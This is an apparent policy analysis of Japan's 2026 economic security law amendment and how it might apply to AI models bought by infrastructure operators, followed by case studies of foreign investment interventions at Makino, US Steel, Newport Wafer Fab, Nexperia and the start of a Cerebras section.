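The largest change to the infrastructure review is the addition of medical care, which must take effect within 18 months of promulgation, by mid-December 2027. It covers the public body that runs Japan's systems for sharing medical records, managing electronic prescriptions and checking patients' insurance, as well as a selected group of hospitals. The government expects to select them from 88 advanced hospitals. It plans to start with at least one in each region and to have at least one in every prefecture about three years later. The expert panel suggested choosing hospitals' critical equipment from that used for patient records, operating theatres and intensive care.

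The law exempts an operator from filing if it or its subsidiary supplies the equipment. But an operator might run its own application on another company's servers and operating system. The amendment also makes clear that the operator must file if certain components come from outside suppliers. This change must take effect by mid-December 2026.

For critical goods, the amendment extends support to services without which a good is useless, such as laying undersea cables or launching satellites. It also gives ministers a clear basis for asking lenders, investors and customers for information when the supply of a critical good is at risk, perhaps because a company plans to close a business or move it abroad. If the problem threatens an approved plan, the minister can ask them to cooperate, for instance by holding talks or reconsidering their plans, according to Cabinet Office slides on the amendment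 (July 2026).

An earlier government chart went further, giving the example of asking potential investors to postpone or rethink an investment, as Tomomi Fukutomi of the law firm Oh-Ebashi shows in a 2026 newsletter on Japan's economic security laws. The Economic Security Promotion Act provides for requests, so an investor could presumably refuse. The panel advised ministers to consider the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA) where necessary, since it includes a power to block investments.

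The amendment also creates a public-private council whose members can share sensitive information under a duty of secrecy. The same government presentation listed artificial general intelligence and shipbuilding as possible topics. The council could help officials learn what AI developers are doing, but it will not regulate them.

### Two links to FEFTA

The government has used the critical goods list when choosing FEFTA's core sectors. It designated semiconductors and cloud programs as critical goods in December 2022 and added related businesses to the core sectors in 2023.

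The other link is the 2025 rule that takes the exemption away from investors with less direct ties to a foreign government when the target is both a core company and a designated operator. Japan's Ministry of Finance calls such targets "specified core operators". In one of the ministry's examples, a few of the investor's directors must help a foreign government gather information, and they make the company's real decisions despite holding too few seats to count as controlling the board. In another, people with the same obligation control the investor's decisions through threats.

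The link through critical goods helps protect chip suppliers and some cloud companies. A company that only develops AI gets no protection from the link through designated operators, because it cannot be designated under the present list of sectors.

### When a bank or power company buys a foreign model

Under the law, critical equipment can be a program, and the government clearly expects some of it to be a cloud service. A planned change to the filing forms, due in the winter of 2026–27, will require operators to name the cloud region where such a service runs. If a component is in a data centre, they will have to give the centre's address and the name of the company that runs it.

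The rules I have described do not mention AI models. How they would apply is therefore partly a matter of inference:

| What a designated operator buys | Likely treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service that serves as critical equipment | Must file | Stated in the planned forms |
| A fraud detection system that helps decide whether a card payment goes through | Must file if a failure could disrupt payments | Stated in the planned card rules, which do not mention AI |
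| A fraud detection system with no direct role in payment decisions | Probably no filing | Inferred from the same rules |
| An AI assistant that drafts office documents | Probably no filing | Inferred, because the service does not depend on it |
| An AI agent that a supplier runs to control the power grid | Probably must file, for both the equipment and the outsourced operation | Inferred from the general definitions |

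The hardest case may be a bank that writes its own payment system and connects it to a foreign developer's model. After the amendment, the bank has to file if the model counts as one of the listed components. The panel's examples of components are servers, operating systems and middleware (software that connects other programs). Whether a model counts will depend on the ordinance for the bank's sector.

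If it does count, reviewers can learn a fair amount about the developer. Suppose a foreign state fund holds 6% of an American AI company. Japan cannot use FEFTA to stop that investment just because Japanese banks use the company's model. But if a designated bank wants to build the model into its payment system, the fund's stake could come up in the review, and the minister could tell the bank to choose another supplier.

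But some of the questions suit AI poorly. The form covers direct shareholders, so the investor behind a fund may not appear unless officials ask for more. Under another planned change, the figures for voting rights can be up to six months old, which is a long time for a start-up that raises money often. It is also unclear whether a model is "made" where its developer's staff work or where the chips that trained it are.

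Updates are another difficulty. An operator generally has to notify or report a change that affects the functions described in its filing, but not a routine bug fix. If a developer replaces a model with a newer one that does the same job but behaves quite differently, the operator could argue that it has nothing to report because the function hasn't changed.

The law also addresses people outside Japan who interfere with a service. The review's definition of sabotage does not cover a model that fails because its developer trained it badly. Such failures are a matter for safety regulation or industry-specific rules.

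Parliament has already linked the Act to the risk of cyberattacks using frontier AI. In May and June 2026, committees in both houses passed resolutions about this risk, naming Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic. They called for stronger protection in each infrastructure sector and for a study of whether the review is adequate. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible, replied that officials would use information about software weaknesses from the government's cyber office in their reviews, and would issue recommendations after installation where necessary. This could make equipment harder to attack, but it does not bring the developer of a model used in an attack under the law unless that developer also supplies a designated operator.

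### Should Japan designate AI developers?

The Cabinet Office's summary of the amendment lists 16 sectors, and none of them is AI, cloud services or data centres. A company that trains models or runs data centres can be a designated operator only if it also has a business in a listed sector, such as a telephone network, and the review then covers the critical equipment of that business.

The expert panel said Japan needed measures to protect the large amounts of data held in data centres and clouds, and perhaps a way to find out where data centres are and who runs them. It noted that the EU and Australia already impose security duties on data centre and cloud companies. But it recommended further study, partly to avoid holding back construction, and the amendment contains no such rules.

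There is a reasonable case for designating AI developers. One example of a hard-to-replace operator in the guidelines is a company whose service several other designated operators depend on. If Japan's banks and power companies came to rely on the same model, its developer would fit that description. If it were designated, the government could review the critical servers and cloud services it uses. Japan's new cyber law will also require designated operators, from October 2026, to register certain important computers and report attacks on them, which might alert the government to an attempt to steal model weights. A designated developer that was also in a core sector would be subject to the stricter FEFTA rule for specified core operators.

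The law's own limits weigh against designating frontier AI developers as infrastructure operators. Regulation must go no further than security reasonably requires, and the infrastructure review is for services whose failure could endanger the country. Few AI services are that critical today, and many customers could switch to another model. A designated Japanese developer might also have to file repeatedly as it changed its servers and cloud suppliers, while a foreign competitor without a designation would not. The review would also miss much of what makes a frontier developer sensitive, because it would cover what the developer buys but not who buys its shares, and would not treat the copying of model weights as a harm in itself.

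I think the case against designation is currently stronger for AI developers than for large cloud and data centre operators, since many infrastructure companies may already depend on the same few operators. Designating either group would require parliament to add a sector, as it did for ports and medical care. Ministers could act sooner on models that infrastructure companies use in critical systems by naming AI models as components in the ordinances for each sector.

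## Two factory cases: Makino Milling Machine and US Steel

In April 2026 the Japanese government stopped MBK Partners, an investment firm that many accounts describe as South Korean, from buying Makino Milling Machine, a Japanese machine tool maker. Ten months earlier the American government had let Nippon Steel of Japan buy US Steel, after first prohibiting the deal. Neither buyer came from a rival country, and each wanted the whole company. Japan's ministers concluded that no conditions would make the Makino purchase safe, while President Trump concluded that a long list of them would be enough for US Steel.

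### The bid for Makino

Makino's machines cut metal to very precise shapes. One of its main products, the five-axis machining centre, can make missile guidance fins, rocket components, car moulds and medical devices, according to K&L Gates' *Japan Blocks Foreign Acquisition on National Security Grounds, Signaling Increased Scrutiny* (2026).

In April 2025 Nidec, a Japanese maker of electric motors, attempted a hostile takeover of Makino. MBK offered a friendly alternative, and on 3 June its acquisition company, MM Holdings (2025), announced a plan to buy all of Makino's shares. The bid was worth more than ¥274 billion and had the support of Makino's management, according to SEISANZAI Japan's *MBK to acquire Makino Milling Machine for over JPY 274 billion* (2025). MBK planned to open the offer to shareholders around December, once authorities in several countries had cleared it.

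Japan was the last country to decide. Germany, Italy and France had approved the investment by early January, according to Makino's *Notice Regarding Update on Progress Toward Implementation of Tender Offer* (2026). At that point, the bidder expected Japan's answer by mid-February, about a month later than it had hoped in December. CFIUS, which reviewed the deal because Makino has a factory in Ohio, also approved it.

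On 22 April 2026, Japan's finance and trade ministers recommended that MM Holdings abandon the purchase. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara confirmed the recommendation the next day and said that a review panel had deliberated beforehand (Seo, 2026, *Japan Says Report That It Recommended MBK Halt Makino Acquisition Is True*). MM Holdings had ten days to respond. It accepted on 30 April and never opened its offer.

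A Japanese fund, Nippon Sangyo Suishin Kiko, proposed to buy Makino instead, according to Jiji Press' *Asian Fund MBK Cancels Makino Milling Machine Bid* (2026). Makino rejected the proposal on 31 July. So the government's decision left the company independent, but shareholders lost the offer they had been waiting for, which management had advised them to accept.

### Harmless facts that add up

The ministers have not published their recommendation. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a notice that MM Holdings issued on 23 April, which Tomomi Fukutomi quotes at length in a newsletter from Oh-Ebashi (2026). By the bidder's account, the ministers reasoned roughly as follows:

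1. Makino makes high-performance machine tools that a buyer could easily divert to military use, so exporting them requires the trade minister's permission.
2. Japanese manufacturers of defence equipment use these machines widely, and Makino holds technology and information about them.
3. Some of Makino's information is not sensitive on its own but could become sensitive when someone combines it with other information.
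4. This includes the purchasing and business information that an owner would need in order to make the company more valuable.

The first two points are familiar from export control. The third goes a good deal further. Suppose a toolmaker's records show that a customer has ordered three five-axis machines, wants them by March, has asked about cutting a particular alloy and has doubled its service visits. None of this is much of a secret. But if the customer makes missile parts, someone who reads the records together could estimate how fast it is expanding production, and at which site. (The example is invented, since the ministers have given none.)

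Information that is sensitive only in combination is difficult to list. An official can list a type of machine or a manufacturing method, but an invoice becomes sensitive only because of what else the reader knows. The Daiwa Institute concludes in a July 2026 report on the case that the authorities worry about an extremely wide range of information, especially in defence supply chains.

The bidder's summary calls for some caution because MM Holdings had an interest in showing that nobody doubted its character. It stressed that the ministers gave no reason concerning MBK's background or capital, beyond noting that a Cayman Islands fund owned all of the bidder's shares. The summary is probably accurate, since the ministers could have contradicted a false account, but officials may also have had concerns about the investor that they chose not to write down.

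If the summary is complete, the reasoning does not depend on who the buyer is, so it would count against almost any foreign company that wanted to own and run a toolmaker with many defence customers. Moran's test does not narrow that group much. As with spying, the number of rival suppliers matters little, because any owner of Makino would learn about its customers.

### Why no condition would do

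Japanese officials usually address this kind of concern with mitigation measures. Before the Makino case, many people in the market thought such measures could solve nearly any problem, because since 2017 the government has been able to enforce an investor's commitments. They also thought a Korean private equity fund was not a high-risk investor. Roku's *Will the MBK–Makino Deal Become a Nightmare for Foreign PE Funds?* points out that the recommendation contradicted both assumptions.

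The ministers accepted that a condition restricting MBK's access to sensitive information might address the security concern, but judged it incompatible with MBK's reasons for buying Makino. Such a condition can work for an investor who holds 5% and waits for the dividend. A private equity firm that buys a whole company usually expects to profit by changing it. To decide which products to drop, which suppliers to press for better terms and which customers to pursue, it needs the order book and purchasing records, which the ministers wanted to protect.

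The better reason for rejecting the safeguard is probably that it would not have lasted. The owner would have a strong commercial motive to look at the records and the power to appoint the directors who guard them, so the restriction would be under constant pressure. Officials outside the company would have trouble noticing if it failed. Harm to the buyer may seem an odd reason for a government to reject a safeguard, since the buyer could decide for itself whether to accept it.

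Fukutomi suggests two structures that might, in theory, have addressed the concern. A foreign fund could buy the company together with Japanese investors and leave the sensitive business to them, or the target could separate that business before the sale. Both differ from the deal MBK proposed. Separation looks difficult for a company like Makino if the same engineers and sales staff serve carmakers and defence manufacturers.

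### Altemira and J-Power

MBK did pass the government's screening for another purchase, and in May 2026 it was about to buy Altemira, a Japanese aluminium can maker, for about ¥117.5 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Asian Fund MBK to Acquire Japanese Aluminum Can Maker Altemira*. Unnamed sources in Metal Packager's *MBK Partners to acquire Japan’s aluminium can maker Altemira* (2026) said the government screened the deal because some of Altemira's materials go into lithium-ion batteries. AlCircle's *MBK completes Altemira acquisition after clearing Japan's security review* reported that MBK completed the purchase within weeks of giving up on Makino.

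MBK Partners sought control of two Japanese manufacturers, Altemira and Makino, under the same law in the same season, and the government allowed the first purchase and stopped the second. This close comparison supports MM Holdings' claim that the government objected to the target, not the buyer. It is also consistent with MBK's record of 22 investments in Japan over twenty years, as reported in its *MBKパートナーズによるアルテミラ・ホールディングス株式会社の株式取得について*. Altemira may have useful battery know-how, but its order book probably reveals little about Japan's defences. The comparison is imperfect because officials may have attached undisclosed conditions to the Altemira purchase.

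Japan had formally intervened only once before, over a much smaller holding. In 2008 the British Children's Investment Fund wanted to raise its stake in the electricity wholesaler J-Power from 9.9% to 20%, according to Osawa, a lawyer who used to work on investment screening at the trade ministry. The government recommended against the increase on grounds of energy security. The fund refused to accept the recommendation, and the ministers issued a binding order 18 days later.

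The sizes of the two stakes, 20% of J-Power and 100% of Makino, fit the harm in each case. A large minority shareholder can press a power company to cut or redirect its equipment spending without seeing any secrets. At Makino the concern was what an owner would need to know, and full ownership made it hard to keep that information from the buyer.

### US Steel, prohibited and then allowed

Nippon Steel first offered to buy US Steel in 2023, for $14.9 billion, or $55 a share. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale. The companies notified CFIUS in March 2024, and the committee referred the case to the president just before Christmas. On 3 January 2025 President Biden prohibited the purchase, citing national security and risks to critical supply chains, as DW reported.

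Trump had also opposed the deal, but in April 2025 he ordered CFIUS to review it again from the beginning, and on 13 June he changed Biden's order. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel Corporation* changed little of the legal reasoning. In it, Trump affirmed Biden's findings that there was credible evidence of a threat and that other laws could not deal with it adequately, and added a finding that conditions could reduce the threat enough.

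The amended order still prohibits the purchase unless the companies sign and continue to comply with a national security agreement, a contract with the government that sets out the investor's mitigation measures. Nippon Steel completed the purchase on 18 June for the same $55 a share it had offered in 2023.

The agreement requires Nippon Steel to invest about $11 billion in US Steel by 2028, according to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the figure at $14 billion, which Pennsylvania lawmakers said included an electric arc furnace.

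Unusually, the American government holds a golden share in US Steel, a single share that gives its holder special powers over a company that other people own. The share lets the president appoint one of the company's directors. US Steel also needs the government's written consent for the decisions below, which are listed in its charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the passage.

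| Decision that needs consent | End date in the clause | Does the power depend on fixed plant? |
|---|---|---|
| Close, idle or sell the Granite City steelworks | June 2027 | Yes |
| Close, idle or sell any other production site | June 2035 | Yes |
| Reduce, waive or delay promised capital investment | None | Mostly |
| Make material changes to raw material and steel sourcing in the US | None | Partly |
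| Change the company's name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad | None | Only for the headquarters |
| Make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers | None | No |
| Let average spot prices over six months fall below 85% of a published index | None | No |
| Accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, with exceptions | None | No |
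| Cut employees' base salaries | June 2030 | No |
| Depart from the monitoring agencies' recommendations on trade cases | None | No |
| Amend the charter | None, with an exception under the agreement | No |

Some of these powers have exceptions. For example, US Steel can idle a plant temporarily or close one because of events beyond its control. Press accounts also describe a veto over moving jobs overseas. The charter passage does not explicitly mention this veto, so it may come from another part of the agreement.

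The powers over plants address the fear that a foreign owner might shrink American steelmaking. They are easier to enforce because a steelworks cannot be moved to Japan quickly, and a buyer that has spent $14.9 billion on mills has a lot to lose by defying the government of the country where they stand. The investment clause is also easier to enforce because the money goes into equipment that inspectors can visit.

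The other powers do not depend on the company having a factory. A government could restrict acquisitions or foreign subsidies at almost any company, but the price clause requires a standard product with a published market price. The clause also has a rather weak connection to security. It discourages US Steel from selling far below the market price, which protects competing steelmakers at least as clearly as it protects the country.

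The charter makes any act without the required consent void. This is a strong sanction against a merger or the sale of a mill, because neither takes effect unless the law recognises it. It is less useful against a shutdown, because the government would still have to get the plant running.

### Granite City and afterwards

The first test of the golden share came within three months, in September 2025, when US Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that operations would stop in November but that it would keep paying them. According to Fortune's sources, Lutnick called the chief executive, Dave Burritt, and said that he would not allow it and that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days.

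The White House later confirmed the intervention, according to the Associated Press' *White House says it blocked U.S. Steel’s decision to stop processing steel* (2025). In a statement quoted by Transport Topics, it said it had threatened to use the share. The company might have argued that it was only idling the plant temporarily, which the charter allows, but it gave way before anyone had to settle the point. This is decent evidence that the power works, at least when a government cares about the plant and a closure is easy to see. It is weaker evidence of how long the protection will last. The specific restriction on closing Granite City ends in June 2027, eight years before the one for other plants.

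In November 2025, Trump delegated the consent powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, and appointed another Commerce official, David Shapiro, to US Steel's board (*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025). Both can serve for as long as they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

The share has also affected pay talks. In 2026 the United Steelworkers were negotiating new contracts with US Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, thought the veto over moving jobs overseas gave the union protections it would normally have to bargain for, according to Bloomberg Law's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). But US Steel can still move work to its non-union plants, which was one of the union's main fears about the sale. Other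 labour experts thought the company might be more cautious about wages and health care because it can't easily change its investment plans if business worsens.

Nippon Steel's investment has begun. In November 2026, River Akira Davis of the New York Times reported in *Japan Attempts to Revive an American Industrial Icon* that the company's engineers were introducing Japanese methods at the Edgar Thomson mill near Pittsburgh, which had seemed close to shutting two years earlier. Workers were clearing land there for a rolling mill the length of five football fields.

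### Secrecy, politics and friendly investors

Neither government published the central document in its case. Nippon Steel and US Steel did not release the national security agreement when they closed the deal, as Fortune noted, and the union complained that week that it still did not know important parts of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* (2025). The public knows the consent powers in detail mainly because US Steel had to file its charter with the US securities regulator. For the Makino case, outsiders have had to rely on the unsuccessful bidder's account.

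Japan's trade ministry, METI, accepts part of this criticism. In slides that mention the Makino recommendation, it says that making reviewers' concerns public is important for transparency and for helping investors predict decisions. Some details can reasonably stay unpublished, as with the criteria for infrastructure reviews, because an exact list of Makino's revealing records would be useful to a spy.

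Critics of the US Steel decision mostly object to its politics. The trade analyst Scott Lincicome, quoted by Techdirt, argues that the American armed forces need very little domestic steel and get none of it from US Steel. He considers the security case bogus and the government's involvement purely political. Moran's reasoning about Oregon Steel supports a similar conclusion, because a product can be vital without a particular supplier being vital. Lutnick defended the golden share on broader grounds, saying it benefits steelworkers, Pennsylvania and manufacturers who buy American steel. Trump wrote in his November letter that national security depends on US Steel's continued operation.

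Several of the conditions support Lincicome's suspicion. It is hard to see how a headquarters in Pittsburgh or a salary floor protects the country from a Japanese shareholder. These conditions make more sense if national security now includes the health of domestic industry, which is how Anil Khurana of Georgetown University interpreted the deal in Fortune. That policy is coherent, but almost any large employer could qualify for protection under it.

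Techdirt objects that the charter names Donald Trump personally as the holder of the consent powers while he is president. When anyone else is president, the powers pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, as PublicSource also reported. Ordinary CFIUS conditions go through agencies from the start. The delegation to Kimmitt has brought the arrangement somewhat closer to that practice, though Trump can take the powers back at any time.

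Both cases give investors from friendly countries reason to be uneasy. Reuben Miller, an analyst at Mergermarket, thought Trump was right to approve the steel deal but warned that foreign companies might now have to take the American government "on as a partner", according to the Herald-Star (2025). Other specialists expected such arrangements only in sensitive and complex cases.

The Japanese trade ministry's slides list the Makino recommendation alongside five foreign interventions between 2020 and 2022. Four of these concerned Chinese investors. The fifth was the French finance minister's opposition to a Canadian convenience store company's bid for a French retailer. The French case provides some precedent for intervening against a buyer from a friendly country, but the list also shows that Makino was far from the usual case. Japan's Ministry of Finance maintains that the 2026 reform is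 still meant to promote sound foreign investment. The Altemira clearance lends some support to that claim, although a fund considering another Japanese toolmaker may not find it very reassuring.

### What officials had to work with

Officials in both countries had the advantage of reviewing the deal before the buyer took over. MBK had made its offer conditional on approval, and Nippon Steel waited about 18 months. A refusal could therefore leave things as they were. Makino kept its records, and nobody had to find out what a foreign owner had already copied.

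The targets were also fairly easy to describe. Makino's best machines need export licences, so the trade ministry had already classed them as sensitive and had a legal definition to work from. The American government could name specific US Steel plants in its conditions, set dollar amounts and dates, and expect local people to report any breach. At Granite City, 800 workers knew of the planned shutdown two months ahead, which gave Lutnick time to make a telephone call.

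There would have been no such warning at Makino. If an owner had pieced together a defence manufacturer's production plans from invoices and service records, the factory would have kept running as before, and selling the shares later would not have erased what the owner knew. Japan could protect the information only by refusing the purchase, whereas the United States could let Nippon Steel buy US Steel and watch what happened to the mills.

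## Chip companies: Nexperia, Newport Wafer Fab and Cerebras

Officials reviewed the Makino and US Steel purchases before the buyers took over, but at two European chip companies, governments intervened after a foreign owner had taken control. In November 2022 the British government ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, to sell Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh factory it had bought the year before. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia itself, almost six years after the Chinese company Wingtech had gained a majority of its shares.

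Nexperia makes simple chips with older production methods, mainly for cars and consumer electronics. It does not make AI processors, but AI servers need simple chips too, for instance to regulate power, and AI processors also pass through several countries before reaching a customer. Cerebras, which designs AI chips in California, is closer to frontier AI. The American government reviewed a plan by its largest customer, the Abu Dhabi company G42, to buy a minority stake in it.

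### Newport Wafer Fab

Nexperia already owned 14% of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in South Wales, when it bought the other 86% on 5 July 2021. Britain's current screening law came into force six months later, but it lets ministers review some earlier deals, and the government used that power to undo Nexperia's purchase. According to Arnold & Porter's *UK Government Unwinds Chinese Acquisition of Welsh Wafers* (2022), this was the first time it had used the power to undo a completed purchase of a company.

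The UK government's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) gives two reasons for the order. The first is that Newport might go back to working on compound semiconductors, which could undermine British capabilities. These chips combine elements such as gallium and nitrogen instead of relying on silicon alone, and some radars use them. The second is the factory's location in South Wales, which has a cluster of companies with expertise in the field. Nexperia could have gained access to that expertise, and its links with the cluster might have kept the other companies out of future national security projects.

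One of these reasons depends on work Newport might resume, and the other on its neighbours. An official who looked only at what the factory was making at the time could have missed both. Similarly, a list of Makino's machines would not have shown the risk in its order book.

The order required Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, which would have returned it to its earlier minority stake. In November 2023, Nexperia agreed to sell the whole factory to Vishay, an American maker of electronic components. According to *Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc* (2024), the UK government allowed the sale in February 2024 on the condition that Vishay tell ministers before it completes any agreement that lets another company use part of the site. Even with an American owner, the government worried that knowledge of compound semiconductors could reach outsiders.

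Nexperia owned all of Newport for more than two and a half years. It probably learned little of value, because the most sensitive work had not restarted. A foreign owner of an AI chip designer could learn much more in that time.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

The Dutch chip company NXP sold Nexperia, then one of its businesses, to Chinese investors in 2017. Wingtech gained a majority stake in Nexperia in December 2019. Vincent Karremans, then the economic affairs minister, gave the Dutch parliament a timeline of what followed (*Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

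From late 2023 Nexperia held voluntary talks with the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs about security concerns. On 18 September 2025 the ministry received the first reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company that he controlled and largely owned. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European factories and laboratories once enough had been moved.

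On 30 September Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that lets ministers secure essential goods in preparation for an emergency, for example by ordering an owner to keep goods where they are. No Dutch government had used this power before, according to *Government intervention* by the Dutch law firm Loyens & Loeff. Karremans applied it to Nexperia's means of production, including its know-how. For up to a year, he could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or its future in Europe, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Ordinary production was to continue.

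The next day, some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, to open an inquiry. The court found good reason to doubt Zhang's management of the company. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) lists the grounds as a conflict of interest and self-enrichment, danger to the group's finances, and improper attempts to dismiss staff and fellow directors. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator.

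The court took control of Nexperia away from its owner, Wingtech, while the minister, Karremans, had a veto. Some accounts, including Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025), say instead that the minister suspended Zhang, the chief executive, and took away Wingtech's votes. In written answers to the lower house of parliament, Karremans denied having sidelined Zhang (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2025).

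The two measures were legally separate but reinforced each other. The state joined the court case and supported the directors' requests. Karremans later told the Tweede Kamer that his order depended heavily on the cooperation of Nexperia's board, which was more likely with Zhang gone.

China responded on 4 October. By the middle of the month, four authorities had each taken hold of a different part of the business:

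| Authority | Measure | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Extended its export restrictions on Wingtech to companies that Wingtech mostly owns | Nexperia's access to American goods and technology |
| Dutch economic affairs minister | Power to block or reverse decisions | Head office and, through it, the subsidiaries |
| Amsterdam court | Suspended Zhang and put the shares under an administrator | Management and shareholder votes |
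| Chinese government | Required export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites | Deliveries to customers |

The American rule appeared on 29 September, one day before the Dutch order, so many people suspected that Washington was behind the intervention. Morgan Lewis mentions reports that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would remain restricted unless it replaced Zhang. Karremans said the Americans played no part in his decision and the earlier talks were mainly about Dutch worries over the rule's effect on Nexperia. This is hard to check because parts of the record are confidential. But the court heard evidence from Nexperia's own directors and found serious problems, so the concerns about Zhang were more than an American pretext.

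### Why screening was no use

The Dutch screening law came into force in June 2023 and applies retroactively only to deals completed since 8 September 2020, according to the law firm Buren. Wingtech had gained its majority stake in Nexperia nine months before that date.

The ministry had already tried to apply the law to a deal by Nexperia. In November 2022 Nexperia bought Nowi, a chip start-up from Delft, and in January 2023 the ministry announced an investigation. Officials eventually concluded that they could not demand a filing because Nowi made neither military goods nor goods with both civilian and military uses, according to Houthoff's *Dutch government allows Nexperia's takeover of Nowi* (2023).

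A longer reach would not have solved the main problem in 2025, which was that there was no acquisition to screen. When members of parliament asked how the intervention related to the EU's planned screening rules, Karremans replied that they covered only intended investments and takeovers, whereas he had acted because of what the chief executive was doing.

A review in 2019 could still have helped. Officials could hardly have predicted Zhang's conduct six years later, but they could have allowed the purchase on condition that Nexperia kept certain factories and technology in Europe. In 2025 the minister could then have enforced that condition against Wingtech instead of turning to a 1952 law that had never been used.

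The newer call-in powers in the EU and Japan would not have covered this case. They apply only to deals no more than five years old, and Wingtech had held its majority for five years and nine months when Karremans acted. In Japan, however, a purchase like Wingtech's would need prior review today because chip manufacturing is a designated sector.

Dutch screening is much more useful when there is a deal to stop. On 25 May 2026 the government prohibited the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider that runs important government systems, including DigiD, the platform people use to log in to public services. Houthoff's *Three years of Vifo Act enforcement* reports that the screening office handled 91 cases in 2025 and took 37 days on average.

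The Goods Availability Act filled the gap at Nexperia, but only because the government read "emergency" broadly. When members of the Tweede Kamer asked which emergency he had in mind, Karremans said that a serious threat to economic security could count as one. The law did not require a specific emergency to be in sight, only a conceivable one. On that reading, ministers could probably intervene at many large manufacturers, including Dutch-owned ones. Karremans also said the government was highly unlikely to use the law again.

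Courts might not accept such a broad reading. Morgan Lewis notes that EU law requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The European Court of Justice recently rejected Hungary's argument that the need to secure supplies of building materials justified a restriction. The Dutch argument is probably stronger, because factories stopped when Nexperia's chips ran short.

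### A company in two halves

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain. It then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where its factories cut them into chips, package them and test them. The European and Asian factories therefore depend on each other to supply customers.

The Dutch order worked through Nexperia's head office, which could instruct subsidiaries anywhere but could not get chips out of China without the Chinese government's permission. As Karremans pointed out, China required export licences rather than banning exports, but slow and uncertain licensing had much the same effect for a while. Nexperia's customers ran short of chips and some had to stop production, even though the Malaysian and Philippine factories kept working normally.

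Carmakers suffered badly. Their European association called on governments to act, and the German competition authority allowed the industry to set up a platform for sharing information about remaining stocks. The authority accepted this unusual cooperation between competitors for six months, with a neutral operator running the platform and offers kept anonymous.

On 1 November the United States and China announced an agreement that included resuming Nexperia's exports. The United States also suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order. China had begun to issue licences, the court's measures were still in place, and he saw no sign that Nexperia was continuing the transfers. The company still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

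Karremans later acknowledged that his order had led to the Chinese measure and so to supply problems around the world. He argues that Europe would otherwise have lost its half of the company. As long as Europe makes the wafers and Asia packages them, each side needs the other. If the wafer factories had left, Europe would have depended entirely on supplies from abroad.

This argument is reasonable but has two weaknesses. First, China restricted exports even though its own factories needed European wafers, so mutual dependence did not prevent a disruption. It may have helped end the disruption quickly, though the wider trade agreement makes that difficult to judge. Second, much of the evidence about the planned closures is secret. The court's findings support what the minister said about Zhang's conduct, but they are weaker evidence that the European factories would soon have closed.

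Production of AI processors is also split between countries. A government that takes control of one of the companies involved might keep that company's technology in the country, but it cannot make other countries keep supplying the company.

### Nexperia in late 2026

Wingtech and Nexperia are now fighting in Dutch and Chinese courts. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) in damages from Nexperia and others for carrying out what it calls discriminatory Dutch measures, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). A court in Dongguan has frozen assets worth about 2.14 billion yuan, as well as Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to a Wingtech filing cited in Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia said the freeze did not affect its daily operations, according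 to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

In November 2026 Nexperia started its own case in Amsterdam. It is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese companies, which it accuses of building a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim.

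On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refuses. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia plan to find out whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). They deny that they want to divide the company, while Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest. A split could make the European half easier to sell. But that half would need somewhere else to package many of its chips, and the mutual dependence that Karremans wanted to preserve would largely disappear.

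### Cerebras and its largest customer

Cerebras designs an unusually large AI chip, which uses an entire wafer for a single processor and is manufactured by TSMC. In 2023 G42 provided 83% of Cerebras' revenue. G42 then agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares by April 2025, which would have given it more than 5% of the company, according to GovCon Wire's *Cerebras likely to delay plans of going public*.

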